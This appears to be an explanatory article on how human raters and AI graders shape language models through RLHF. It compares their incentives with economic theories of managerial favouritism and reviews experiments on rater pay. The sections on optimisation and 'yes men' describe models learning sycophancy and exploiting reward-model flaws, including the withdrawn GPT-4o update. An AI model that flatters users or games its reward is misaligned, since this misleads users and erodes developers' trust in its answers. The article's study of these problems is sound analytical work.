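# Incentives for human raters and AI graders in model training

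## How does an evaluator's choice end up in a model?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting the next word in very large collections of text. A model trained only this way reproduces whatever the text contains, including harmful and useless material, so developers train it further on judgements of its answers. An evaluator is any person or system that supplies these judgements. Some evaluators are raters, people who compare or score answers, usually for pay. Others are users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a growing share are AI graders, language models that do the rater's job. Training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that evaluators choose. An evaluator that is careless or favours flattery therefore affects everyone who later uses the model, and the way a developer pays, checks and retains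 its evaluators affects how the model behaves.

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) breaks it into four steps. Raters rank possible outputs of a language model. Developers combine the rankings where several raters judged the same output. They then fit a reward model, which gives any new output a numerical score, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

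### From the screen to a score

In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Lambert gives a simple example in which a prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The rater picks answer A, which names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, over answer B, which mentions light and the atmosphere and trails off into "basically just physics".

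Raters may have finer options than simply picking the better of two answers. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes five-point scales that allow a tie and an eight-point scale, used in Anthropic's early work, that forces the rater to lean one way. Developers usually discard this extra detail and keep only which answer won. Meta used the strength of preference to train Llama 2, but stopped doing so for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Because the rater only compares the answers, a wrong answer can win if the rater thinks the other one is worse.

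To turn wins and losses into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Let *a* and *b* be the scores of the two answers. Then

P(A chosen over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 0.85 gives 70%. In reverse, the formula converts a share of wins into a gap, which is the natural logarithm of the odds (wins divided by losses), or log-odds.

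The reward model is typically a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. During training it scores both answers, and the training procedure penalises it by −log P, where P is the probability that the formula gives to the rater's actual choice. Suppose A currently scores 0.5 higher than B, so the formula predicts that raters will choose A 62% of the time. Each choice of A widens the gap in proportion to 0.38, the predicted probability of B, and each choice of B narrows it in proportion to 0.62, the predicted probability of A. If 62% of raters do choose A, these adjustments cancel and the gap stays the same. The fitted score therefore reflects how often evaluators chose one kind of answer over another, and training provides no other information about quality.

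This formula is popular, but it is less clear why it should suit the job. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that it comes from matching players in games, whereas raters compare only a few of the possible answers. A chess player meets many opponents, but an answer about the sky may appear in a single comparison. The reward model has to fill the gaps by attaching value to features that recur across answers, such as precision, length or a warm tone, and it combines all of these into one number.

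### From the score to the trained model

In the reinforcement learning step, the model in training writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of whatever scored well. Left alone, this would drive the model towards any odd text that happened to score highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The quantity to maximise is

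average score − λ × distance from the starting model

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and λ sets how heavily it counts.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs of chosen and rejected answers but skips the separate reward model. It directly raises the trained model's probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Raters see the same screen and make the same mistakes with either method.

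An AI grader can replace the human rater. In Constitutional AI, according to the language-model newsletter Interconnects, a language model judges which of two answers better fits a principle drawn at random from a written list, and RLHF then continues as it would with a human's choice. An AI grader can also replace the reward model. During reinforcement learning, it scores each new answer against a rubric written for that prompt, and the score is the reward. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert attributes the spread of AI-generated training data to cost and speed, and notes that it worked only once GPT-4-class models arrived. Manning, which publishes his textbook, describes arrangements in which people handle hard or sensitive cases and AI graders handle high-volume work. How developers divide this work for the newest models is not public. Developers may need no evaluator when a program can check the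 answer, as with many math problems.

### Noise, bias and favouritism

How evaluators' errors affect a model depends on whether the errors share a direction. Errors without a shared direction, or noise, vary from one judgement to the next and tend to cancel when many judgements are combined. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models noise by assuming that a rater pays attention on some comparisons and picks at random on the rest.

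Suppose attentive raters choose A 70% of the time, and 40% of labels are coin flips. A then wins 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62% of comparisons. The gap in log-odds shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49 but stays positive, as it would at any rate of coin-flipping below 100%. The coin flips mostly add expense, because the developer needs more labels to detect A's lead. That lead over an even split falls from 20 percentage points to 12, and the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the lead, so the developer needs nearly three times as many. Noisy labels are common, and Liu and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets.

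This analysis assumes, for simplicity, that a rater pays equal attention to every comparison. If raters choose at random mainly when comparing long technical answers, the gaps between the reward model's scores shrink only for those answers, and the model underrates technical accuracy relative to, say, friendliness.

Bias is error in the same direction across judgements. Suppose every rater adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing a flattering answer. That answer will then win about 62% of comparisons with an equally good answer that doesn't flatter, when it should win 50%. Adding raters with the same bias doesn't correct this. The standard error falls from about 5 percentage points with 100 comparisons to about half a point with 10,000, but the measured win rate converges on 62%, so the developer becomes more certain of an incorrect estimate.

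Both examples end at 62%, so fitting a reward model to either set of choices gives nearly the same gap, 0.49 or 0.50. This is a practical difficulty because in the coin-flip case A is better and the raters were careless, while in the flattery case neither answer is better and the raters may have been attentive throughout.

Checking whether raters agree with one another does not reliably separate the cases either, because raters who share a bias will agree on it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an example in which a fifth of all judgements come from raters under strain, and strain moves their choices by 15 percentage points. An even split then becomes 53 to 47, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.12. The paper also shows that raters who share working conditions provide less information than their number suggests. A thousand raters in groups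 of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation does not change the average shift, which is still 3 points. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has yet tested the underlying hypothesis, that distressing work pushes raters towards emotionally validating answers, on the raters who compare model outputs.

Favouritism is a bias towards an output because of who or what produced it, or because it pleases the evaluator, rather than because of its quality. A rater shows favouritism by scoring an answer higher because it echoes the rater's own politics, and an AI grader does so by scoring its own outputs above others of equal quality. Raters who give too much weight to an answer's opening words are also biased, but they are not showing favouritism.

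### Why optimisation enlarges a small shared tilt

Raters who choose flattery 62% of the time do not necessarily produce a model that flatters 62% of the time. The goal of reinforcement learning is a high score, and copying the raters' proportions is no part of it. For the objective given above, the best attainable model multiplies the starting odds of A against B by e^((a − b)/λ). With λ at 1 and even starting odds, the model reproduces the raters' split exactly. With a weaker penalty it overshoots, as the formula shows for two answers of equal quality, one of which enjoys a shared tilt:

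| Shared tilt in log-odds | Raters choose the favoured answer | Model gives it, λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 53% | 53% | 56% | 77% |
| 0.50 | 62% | 62% | 73% | 99% |

The favoured answer can even be the worse one. If B is better by 0.3 but A gains 0.5 from flattery, raters choose A 55% of the time, and at λ = 0.1 the model produces A 88% of the time. Optimisation amplifies real differences in quality in the same way, which is why developers use it. But a bias that raters share favours a feature found across thousands of prompts, so the model can gain reward from it on all of them, whereas one rater's mistake on one pair doesn't offer a repeated reward.

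*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this for sycophancy, a model's habit of endorsing what the user already believes. Under light optimisation, agreement with a false belief increases when the starting model's agreeing answers score higher on average than its correcting ones. The effect is largest when the starting model's answers are split between agreeing and correcting, and disappears when they are all of one kind. The raters' choices affect the result through their average log-odds, so a few comparisons in which nearly everyone chose the correction can outweigh many in which agreement won narrowly.

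They also tested the idea on factual questions in which the user signals a wrong belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Generating more candidates increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and reduced it on the others. The prompts were built to invite agreement, so the 30 to 40% figure can't be applied to everyday use. The reversal is stronger evidence because it links the direction of the change to the reward rather than to optimisation itself.

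This kind of failure can also happen when the evaluator is unbiased. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert describes an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a large reward model labelled all the comparisons, and its labels were treated as correct. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score peaked and then fell. Because the large model was correct by definition, the decline came from the smaller models copying it imperfectly. Better data and larger reward models help with that problem, but they would also lead to more accurate copying of any bias the evaluators share.

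In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days because it validated nearly anything users told it. OpenAI reported that the update had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's statement that the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had until then kept sycophancy down. Users in the trial had preferred the new version, but expert testers had said that something felt off. OpenAI presented this as an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of the clicks, so the case is consistent with the mechanism but does not prove it.

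### Where payment, accountability and tenure come in

Payment most directly affects how much effort evaluators make, and therefore how noisy their verdicts are. Accountability, the expectation of having to answer for a verdict, could reduce noise by making evaluators more careful. It could also reduce bias if whoever checks the verdict does not share the evaluator's bias, but it could add a new bias if evaluators merely guess what the checker wants to see. Tenure, meaning how long and how securely an evaluator stays in the role, could reduce noise through practice, but it could also give a bias more time to become habitual and shape the model.

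Getting raters to put in more effort can also strengthen the effect of their bias on the reward model. If 40% of labels are random, the raters' lean toward flattery drops from 0.5 to about 0.30 in the reward model, and the real quality gap drops from 0.85 to 0.49. A bonus that ends the random labeling restores both to their full size. Payment can correct a lean that raters share only if it depends on something other than their shared opinion. But some bias comes from saving effort, as when a rater always picks the longer answer, and paying for attention would then reduce both bias and random error.

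## How do raters and AI graders differ from managers who choose promotions?

Economists studied biased evaluators long before anyone trained a language model on ratings, and much of their work concerns managers. A manager choosing which of two subordinates to promote has a task much like a rater's. Quality is hard to measure, and the firm acts on the manager's opinion of it. Economic theory explains when such an evaluator will favour one candidate and what discourages favouritism. But it assumes that the evaluator likes some candidates more than others and gains or loses from the choice. Raters seldom gain or lose from their choices, and it isn't obvious what either assumption would mean for an AI grader.

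### The price of a biased report

Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, built the theory that later work extends. In their model, a supervisor observes a worker's performance and reports it to the firm, which uses the report to set the worker's pay. The supervisor cares about their own pay and, to some degree, the worker's. If they like the worker, an extra $10 in the worker's wage might please them as much as an extra $2 in their own. If they dislike the worker, the worker's extra pay bothers them. The firm can't observe these feelings, but it has some separate information about performance, such as an output figure. It cuts the supervisor's pay in proportion to the square of the gap between the report and that figure.

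These assumptions determine how far the supervisor will exaggerate. One more point in the report brings a benefit equal to the supervisor's liking for the worker times the pay that each point carries. It also raises the expected penalty, by more and more as the exaggeration grows. The supervisor stops where the two balance:

exaggeration = liking × pay per reported point / penalty rate

With a liking of 0.2, pay of 10 per point and a penalty rate of 1, the supervisor adds 2 points. Either halving the pay per point or doubling the penalty rate reduces this to 1. With no penalty, nothing in the theory limits the exaggeration.

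A supervisor who can't see the work well makes random mistakes of the same size whether or not money depends on the report. Favouritism, however, grows with the money, so a firm that ties pay more tightly to appraisals to motivate its workers also makes the appraisals less truthful. Prendergast and Topel cite a study of US Navy supervisors, who considered the consequences of a high or low rating and shaded their ratings accordingly.

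Firms can respond by giving a supervisor's opinion less weight than its accuracy justifies, and more weight to measures the supervisor can't influence, such as years of service. Prendergast and Topel call this bureaucracy. One of their examples is the economics department of a major American university, which grants tenure to junior staff who have published six articles in refereed journals, including one in a top-five journal, and gives little weight to senior colleagues' opinions of the research. Firms can also separate appraisals from pay. Supervisors then have less reason to inflate them, and the firm can still use them to decide who needs training or would suit another job.

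A firm that knows how much supervisors exaggerate on average can subtract that amount from their ratings. Prendergast and Topel point out that this works because the supervisors in their model report on a continuous scale. If a supervisor could only report "good" or "bad", it would be much harder for the firm to work out genuine performance. A rater's choice between two answers is similarly coarse. If raters always pick the flattering answer, their choices contain no information about which answer was better, and no later correction can recover it.

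### What a share in profit does to a promotion

The penalty in this theory comes from checking the supervisor's report. Berger, Herbertz and Sliwka (2011), in *Managerial Incentives and Favoritism in Promotion Decisions*, studied a different deterrent, where the manager loses money by promoting the wrong person. Two employees compete for a higher post. The manager estimates their abilities from their performance and promotes one, who gets a wage rise. The manager receives a share of the company's profit, and ability adds *k* times as much to profit in the higher post as in the lower one, with *k* above 1.

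Promoting the abler candidate therefore adds (*k* − 1) times the difference in ability to profit, and the manager receives a share of that. Promoting the better-liked candidate gives the manager satisfaction equal to the difference in liking times the wage rise. The less-liked candidate wins only with

lead in expected ability ≥ (difference in liking × wage rise) / (profit share × (*k* − 1))

Berger and colleagues illustrate this with a wage rise of 10 and a *k* of 3. If the difference in liking is 0.2, the numerator is 2. At a profit share of 0.1, the denominator is 0.2, so the less-liked candidate needs a lead of 10. At a profit share of 0.5, the denominator is 1, so the required lead is 2.

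In the same example, the difference in ability between two candidates has a standard deviation of about 2.2. A lead of 10 is more than four standard deviations, so the less-liked candidate almost never gets the post. A lead of 2 is less than one. Even if the manager could see ability perfectly, the less-liked candidate would have such a lead only about 19% of the time, whereas an impartial manager would promote them half the time. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the 2.2 describes one candidate or the gap between two. If it describes one candidate, the 19% rises to about 26%.)

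Most of the improvement comes from the first small share of profit. Raising the share from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the required lead from 10 to 5, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 cuts it only from 2 to 1. Favouritism also reduces both candidates' effort before the promotion, because they expect performance to matter less.

To test the theory, Berger and colleagues used a 2006 survey of 305 German firms and about 36,000 of their employees. The survey asked employees how far they agreed that "promotions go to those who best deserve them". In firms where managers had performance-related pay, 36.7% agreed, compared with 29.5% in firms where managers had none, after adjustment for industry, firm size and the presence of a works council. The difference was about as large in firms where less than 10% of managers' pay was variable as in firms where more than 20% was.

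That last result fits the theory, in which a small share has most of the effect. It also fits another explanation, that performance pay may simply be a sign of a professionally run firm, in which case the amount of variable pay would make little difference. Firms that paid managers for performance were much more likely to pay other workers that way too, and adjusting for this and other characteristics reduces the gap from about 7 percentage points to 4.5. The pay schemes were not randomly assigned. The survey also measures employees' opinions of promotions, and satisfied employees may rate everything about their firm highly. The survey supports the idea that a stake restrains favouritism, but it doesn't show by how much.

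### What happened when managers' incentives changed

A field experiment on a British fruit farm gives stronger evidence, although it concerns help at work rather than promotion. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2006), in *Social Connections and Incentives in the Workplace*, studied managers who each looked after about twenty pickers. The managers assigned pickers to rows and replaced their full crates. The farm paid pickers by the kilogram, so a manager could raise a friend's earnings by assigning them a row with plenty of fruit or bringing a new crate promptly.

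Managers and pickers were students from eight Eastern European countries who lived on the farm. The researchers treated two people as connected if they had the same nationality, lived near each other or had arrived at about the same time. Because the farm reassigned pickers every day, the researchers could compare the same picker under connected and unconnected managers. When managers earned a fixed wage, a picker was 9.5% more productive under a connected manager. This advantage disappeared after the researchers added a bonus that rose with the average productivity of the pickers on the field. In a 2008 version of the paper, Bandiera and colleagues reported that managers on fixed wages had favoured connected pickers whatever their ability, while managers with bonuses gave their attention to able pickers, connected or not.

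The bonus also hurt some workers. Average productivity on the farm rose by 21%, according to a companion paper summarised by the Innovation Growth Lab, but part of that gain came from employing the least able pickers less often and dismissing them more readily. Earnings became more unequal.

Paying managers for their team's results can also bias them toward keeping good workers, because those results suffer when a strong member leaves. In *Talent Hoarding in Organizations*, Haegele (2022) examined managers at a large manufacturer who held on to good workers when those workers should have moved to better jobs elsewhere in the firm. Three-quarters of the managers surveyed said that hoarding occurs, but they were describing managers in general, not their own behavior.

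The firm's records offer better evidence than the survey. In an American Economic Association interview, *When managers try to keep their best workers from moving into other departments* (2026), Haegele explains that managers there rate each worker's past performance and potential at the same time. The worker sees the performance rating, which stays largely private, while the personnel department circulates the potential rating. A manager who wants to hide a good worker can therefore rate performance high and potential low. Haegele found wider gaps between the two ratings where managers had more money at stake, where teams were small, and in jobs where outsiders could less easily see talent.

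She also looked at the months after managers learned that they would be transferring, when they had little reason left to hold anyone back. Job applications from their teams rose by almost 80%. Workers might have applied then for other reasons, such as doubts about the new manager, but the pattern in the ratings also suggests hoarding.

A stake in team results made the fruit-farm managers fairer, because the owner also wanted more fruit per picker. It made the factory managers less honest, because a team could do better at the firm's expense. A stake therefore improves an evaluator's judgement only if it is tied to the result that the organisation cares about, and a stake in something narrower can make the judgement worse.

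### Manager, rater and AI grader compared

In the comparison below, "candidate" means either the employee hoping for promotion or the answer being graded. The entries describe common arrangements, but developers' practices vary.

| | Manager | Rater | AI grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | Works with the person promoted or loses them to another team; may have a bonus | Pay for the task, which rarely depends on how the trained model turns out | No pay; developers may retrain or replace it |
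| Acquaintance with the candidate | Months or years | Usually a few minutes with an unsigned text | An unsigned text, which may resemble the grader's own writing |
| Number of decisions | Few | Hundreds or thousands | Potentially millions |
| Aggregation | Often one person's decision | Developers pool the choices of many raters | One grader may decide every case |
| Appeal | Possible, but often fruitless | None, unless the developer rechecks the choice | None, unless the developer rechecks the score |
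| Candidate's response | Works harder, lobbies, gives up or leaves | Training moves the model towards what raters choose | Training moves the model towards what scores well |

The promotion formula makes no prediction when the evaluator is a rater, because it becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The top of the fraction is zero because neither answer gets a wage rise, so the rater can't do a friend a favour. The bottom is zero because the rater has no share in the developer's profit. The rater's choice then depends on things the theory omits, such as how carefully the rater reads.

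A rater may still enjoy choosing an answer that agrees with their politics. That enjoyment doesn't depend on anyone's wage, so it stays on the top of the fraction while the bottom remains zero. Taken literally, the formula then lets even a slight preference outweigh any difference in quality. Most raters presumably behave better than that, out of conscientiousness or because someone checks their work. But the theory identifies a real weakness in the arrangement, since raters lose nothing by choosing the worse answer.

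An AI grader "likes" some outputs only in the sense that it tends to score them higher than others of equal quality. This tendency comes from its training, and the grader has no income to weigh against it. In experiments, some graders do favour certain outputs, including their own, but a theory based on personal gain can't explain why.

The number of evaluators changes which kind of favouritism matters. Within a firm, one manager's friendship can decide who gets a post. When a developer pools the choices of a hundred raters, their individual preferences mostly cancel and their shared ones remain. Suppose each rater leans at random towards or away from a chatty style, typically by 0.5 in log-odds. The average lean across a hundred raters is then typically about 0.05 in either direction. If the developer optimises with a drift penalty λ of 0.1, an average lean of 0.05 towards the chatty style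 still makes the trained model choose it over an equally good plain one about 62% of the time.

If a single AI grader has a lean of 0.5, no other graders offset it. At the same penalty, the trained model chooses the chatty style about 99% of the time. The grader's lean has the same effect as a bias that all raters share, even though it would be only one person's quirk in a group of a hundred. Asking the same grader again removes some random variation but not the lean.

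Employees can complain, although it may not help them much. Prendergast and Topel cite a survey of grievance procedures at 128 firms, almost half of which never overturned a supervisor's decision in the period studied. No one complains on behalf of a losing answer, so developers who want to find wrongly rejected answers have to go back and look for them.

Biased evaluation also does a different kind of harm in model training. *The Costs of Workplace Favoritism* (Li, 2019) studied promotions in public high schools in four Chinese cities. Teachers who shared a home town or college with the principal were twice as likely to be promoted as comparable colleagues. This bias shrank after a reform required principals to show staff the applicants' profiles. After a promotion that teachers would have considered unfair, colleagues who hadn't applied taught less effectively, by 0.35 standard deviations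 on a measure based on pupils' test scores, and became 16% more likely to quit. A language model in training has no morale to damage, but the training procedure keeps adjusting it towards high scores, fair or unfair, so it produces more of whatever a biased evaluator favours.

### "Yes men" and sycophancy

Employees can adapt to a biased evaluator too, by telling the boss what the boss already thinks. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that this can happen even when the boss wants the truth. *Why Yes Men*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the basic case, in which a boss needs to estimate a number, such as the best setting for a design. An employee can investigate, and working harder produces a more accurate answer. The boss has a rougher estimate of their own. If no one will learn the true number, the boss can encourage hard work only by rewarding answers close to that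 rough estimate. An employee who has some idea of the boss's view then has a reason to shift their answer towards it.

Vanity plays no part in this. Agreement is a side effect of paying for effort that the boss can't otherwise assess.

Rusinowska and Vergopoulos (2016), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations*, combined this behaviour with Prendergast and Topel's biased supervisor. In their theory, a manager likes a worker more when the worker's stated opinion is close to the manager's own, and then exaggerates the worker's performance. Misstating an opinion costs the worker something, so the worker settles on a compromise between the two views:

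stated opinion = (*m* × manager's opinion + *o* × own opinion) / (*m* + *o*)

Here *m* is the square of the pay per reported point, divided by the penalty rate for the manager's bias, and *o* is 1 plus the worker's cost of effort. Suppose the worker's honest opinion is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the manager's is 0.8. If *m* and *o* are equal, the worker says 0.5. If the firm cuts the penalty rate to a quarter and the worker's effort stays the same, *m* quadruples and the worker says 0.68. Pay per point is squared because raising it makes the manager exaggerate more and also makes each exaggerated point worth more to the worker. Halving the pay per point therefore cuts *m* to a quarter.

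Sycophancy in language models arises under a similar condition. A user with a mistaken belief often can't tell whether an answer is right, but can easily tell whether it agrees with them. If their approval counts as the reward, the model gets more reward for agreeing. Such a user resembles the boss more closely than a hired rater does, because the answer concerns the user's own opinion. The parallel also suggests that sycophancy should be weakest on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result and the evaluator's opinion doesn't affect the score.

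The parallel is weaker in how the agreement develops. Employees who lobby a boss have to guess what the boss believes, sometimes wrongly, and they have limited time to flatter. Training directly reinforces whatever wins approval, so no one has to guess the evaluators' beliefs or intend to flatter them. It can also pick up preferences that the evaluators never noticed in themselves, provided that those preferences affect the scores.

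An employee's honesty also has some protection that training lacks. In Rusinowska and Vergopoulos's theory, misstating an opinion has a downside for the worker, which keeps the worker from agreeing completely. The nearest equivalent in training is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, but that penalty preserves the starting model's habits whether or not they are honest. If the starting model already agrees with users too readily, the penalty helps preserve that tendency.

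Managers can also learn to discount praise. Rusinowska and Vergopoulos find that the manager and the firm both do better when the manager tries to work out the worker's real opinion, and a manager who has known someone for years has plenty of evidence to use. A rater sees one answer with no history. The standard reward model is then trained on the rater's choices without correcting for answers that won because they agreed with the rater.

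Evaluators can become yes men themselves. In Prendergast and Topel's model, a supervisor whose reports are checked against the firm's own information reports a mixture of what they saw and what the firm probably expects. If their own observation is worthless, they report only the expected result. In a 1993 version of the paper, Prendergast and Topel listed the creation of yes men among the problems with monitoring supervisors directly. A rater whose choices must match a developer's reference answers is in a similar position, and may learn to predict those answers instead of judging the text.

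### Which remedies carry over

Rules carry over from firms to model training most easily. A firm that promotes by seniority replaces a manager's opinion with a measure the manager can't bend, and a developer can do the same with a program that checks mathematical answers. The program is better than seniority because it also tracks quality. Many other rules are riskier in training than in a firm, because a model can quickly learn to satisfy them, while an employee can't speed up ten years of service. If a rule rewards longer answers or more citations, the model will produce them whether or not they are useful. The developer therefore needs rules that are hard to satisfy without doing the task well.

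Weakening the link between rating and reward also works in model training, but for a different reason. In a firm, lower stakes make the supervisor more honest because an exaggerated report does less to help a friend. A rater usually doesn't know how strongly training will act on a choice, so changing that strength affects only how closely the model follows the choice, not the choice itself. Raising the drift penalty λ therefore limits the effect of a shared bias, but the developer gives up some real improvement.

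Prendergast suggests that firms may do best to drop incentive pay altogether where it would make employees dishonest. An employee on a fixed salary can still report what they think, but a model that receives no reward learns nothing from the evaluator, so developers can't drop rewards everywhere. They could drop them selectively, for instance by leaving out approval scores on questions where the user has already stated an opinion.

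A closer counterpart to separating appraisal from reward is for a developer to keep some evaluators out of training and use their judgement only to decide whether a model is fit for release. The model then can't be trained to please those evaluators specifically, although it may still learn to exploit any bias they share with the evaluators used in training. The arrangement also depends on the developer heeding their judgement. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update even though its expert testers had doubts about it.

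A share in results, which worked so well on the fruit farm, is the hardest incentive to apply to raters and AI graders. The farm's bonus depended on one field on one day, usually with about three managers present, so each manager could noticeably affect it. Suppose that a hundred raters contribute equally to a reward model, and that careful work by all of them would earn each a $1,000 bonus. One rater's care accounts for roughly a hundredth of the improvement, so it adds only about $10 to that rater's bonus. The money would also arrive long after the work, since the developer has to train and test the model first. A cash bonus would give an AI grader no incentive.

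Measuring the result is also difficult. The farm could weigh its fruit, and the weight didn't depend on whether anyone liked the picker. Developers often judge a finished model's advice, explanations and most other writing by collecting more opinions. If those opinions come from users who enjoy being agreed with, a bonus based on them would pay raters to choose flattery.

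## On what terms do raters work, and does payment change what they choose?

Raters who compare model outputs are typically paid by the comparison or by the hour, and they can lose the work for carelessness. These terms affect how closely raters read and how long they spend on difficult comparisons. It is less clear whether the terms change which answers raters prefer, such as warm ones over blunt ones. Most experiments on paid raters use tasks with a known answer, like finding spelling mistakes, so they provide better evidence about effort than about preference.

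### Contracts, entry tests and time limits

Developers often hire raters as contractors through another company. To help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*). Applicants took a test that compared their judgements with the researchers'. The contractors who labelled the training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

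A test like this selects for agreement with the researchers' preferences as well as for careful reading. An applicant who reads closely but weighs politeness against accuracy differently from the researchers is more likely to fail.

Mercor, a company that recruits people to produce and judge training data, gives its own view of pay in Mercor's *Incentive Structures*, an undated page for customers. It recommends an hourly wage over a fee per task, at least at the start of a project. With a fee per task, according to Mercor, raters hurry, take shortcuts and skip hard items for easy ones, and the customer has to recalculate the fee whenever the instructions change. Mercor has an interest in this advice, since it takes a percentage of what raters earn. The page also lists ways of adjusting each scheme, with their drawbacks:

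| Term of payment | What it encourages | Drawback, according to Mercor |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per task | Lower cost per item | Rushed work, avoidance of hard tasks |
| Hourly wage | Time for hard tasks | No reason to work efficiently |
| Hourly wage plus a bonus per task | More output | Some rushing returns |
| Hourly wage with a cap on paid time per task | Less idling | Raters avoid tasks that would take longer than the cap |
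| Fee adjusted for quality | Better work | Disputes over the quality score |

Mercor also advises customers to treat raters as independent contractors, because nobody can predict how long a project will last. In the United States, contractors choose their own hours and can work for several clients, but they don't get paid leave or health insurance and have no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime pay.

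Press reports describe such terms from the point of view of people who rate Google's AI products. The Guardian (2025) reported in *How Thousands of "Overworked, Underpaid" Humans Train Google's AI to Seem Smart* that some raters at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, had their time per task cut from 30 minutes to 15. Wired (2025) reported the same month, in *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*, that GlobalLogic had dismissed more than 200 raters without warning. Raters hired directly by GlobalLogic earned around $30 an hour, while those hired through agencies earned around $20 for the same work. Both articles rely largely on workers' accounts and concern a single contractor, so the terms they describe may not be typical.

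Most experiments on payment took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The person or firm that posts a task, called the requester, can reject finished work. The worker then loses the fee and some of their approval rating, which other requesters use to decide who may take their tasks. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with help from AI. Of these, 83 mentioned a base payment, usually without explaining how the researchers had chosen it.

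A Mechanical Turk worker may spend ten minutes on a task and never return, whereas a contractor may depend on one project for months. The effects in these experiments may therefore be larger or smaller among people who rate model outputs.

### What extra money buys

Higher pay can produce more work without producing better work. In a 2009 experiment on Mechanical Turk, Mason and Watts varied the fee for a task and let people do as many as they liked. *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) recounts that a higher fee led people to complete more tasks but did not improve quality. Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, the tendency to judge an amount against the first figure one sees. The better-paid workers thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than the others. The payment scheme mattered more than the amount. People put in more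 effort when they had to finish a whole bundle of items to earn anything than when they earned a fee for each item.

Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, compared fourteen financial and social schemes on a task closer to rating, answering questions about a website's content. Most schemes made little difference. The best results came from combining money with a reason to think about other people's answers. One successful scheme reduced the pay of workers who disagreed with others. Another, the Bayesian truth serum, asked workers to predict their peers' answers and promised a better chance of a bonus for answers that were more common than predicted. Shaw and his co-authors thought that considering other people's responses made workers more objective. Even under the best scheme, workers got only about 40% of the hardest questions right, compared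 with the 20% expected from guessing.

The bonuses in that study may have been too small to test financial incentives fairly. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, point out that Shaw's workers could add only 3 cents to a base payment of 30. They ran experiments with larger sums. In the first, they inserted 20 spelling mistakes into an article of 500 to 700 words and had 1,000 people look for them. Everyone could earn 50 cents, and some could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. People offered the bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those who weren't.

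Another group received the extra dollar whatever they found, and also found 1.3 more. A later experiment with pairs of pictures suggests that gratitude for an unexpected gift doesn't explain this, because people who knew about the higher pay from the start did about as well as those who learned of it after accepting the task.

Ho and colleagues suggest that workers treat all pay on Mechanical Turk as conditional, because they fear rejection. In their theory, a worker takes more care when

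base pay × rise in chance of acceptance + bonus × rise in chance of bonus > cost of the extra care

Suppose a second reading raises the chance of acceptance from 80% to 95%, and the worker wouldn't do it for less than 12 cents. With 50 cents at stake, the second reading is worth 7.5 cents, so the worker skips it. With $1.50 at stake, it is worth 22.5 cents, so the worker does it, even without a separate bonus for quality. If the requester guarantees acceptance, the second reading is worth nothing to the worker.

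Another result from the first experiment fits this account. Among workers offered no bonus, those who learned that finding a single mistake would earn the base payment found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those who had no such assurance. A contractor who can lose a project without warning may likewise work as if every hour's pay were conditional, although no one has tested this on the raters who train models. Such a worker also has to guess what would count as a failure, and may aim for whatever a reviewer seems to want.

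A conditional bonus was still cheaper, costing Ho and colleagues an average of 97 cents per worker, compared with $1.50 for paying everyone the extra dollar. Its terms mattered little as long as workers could reach the target and cared about the reward. Gains were similar whether workers had to find 25% or 75% of the mistakes that others found, but a target of 100% gave no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up. A bonus of 5 cents had almost no effect. Across the amounts tested, each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more mistakes found.

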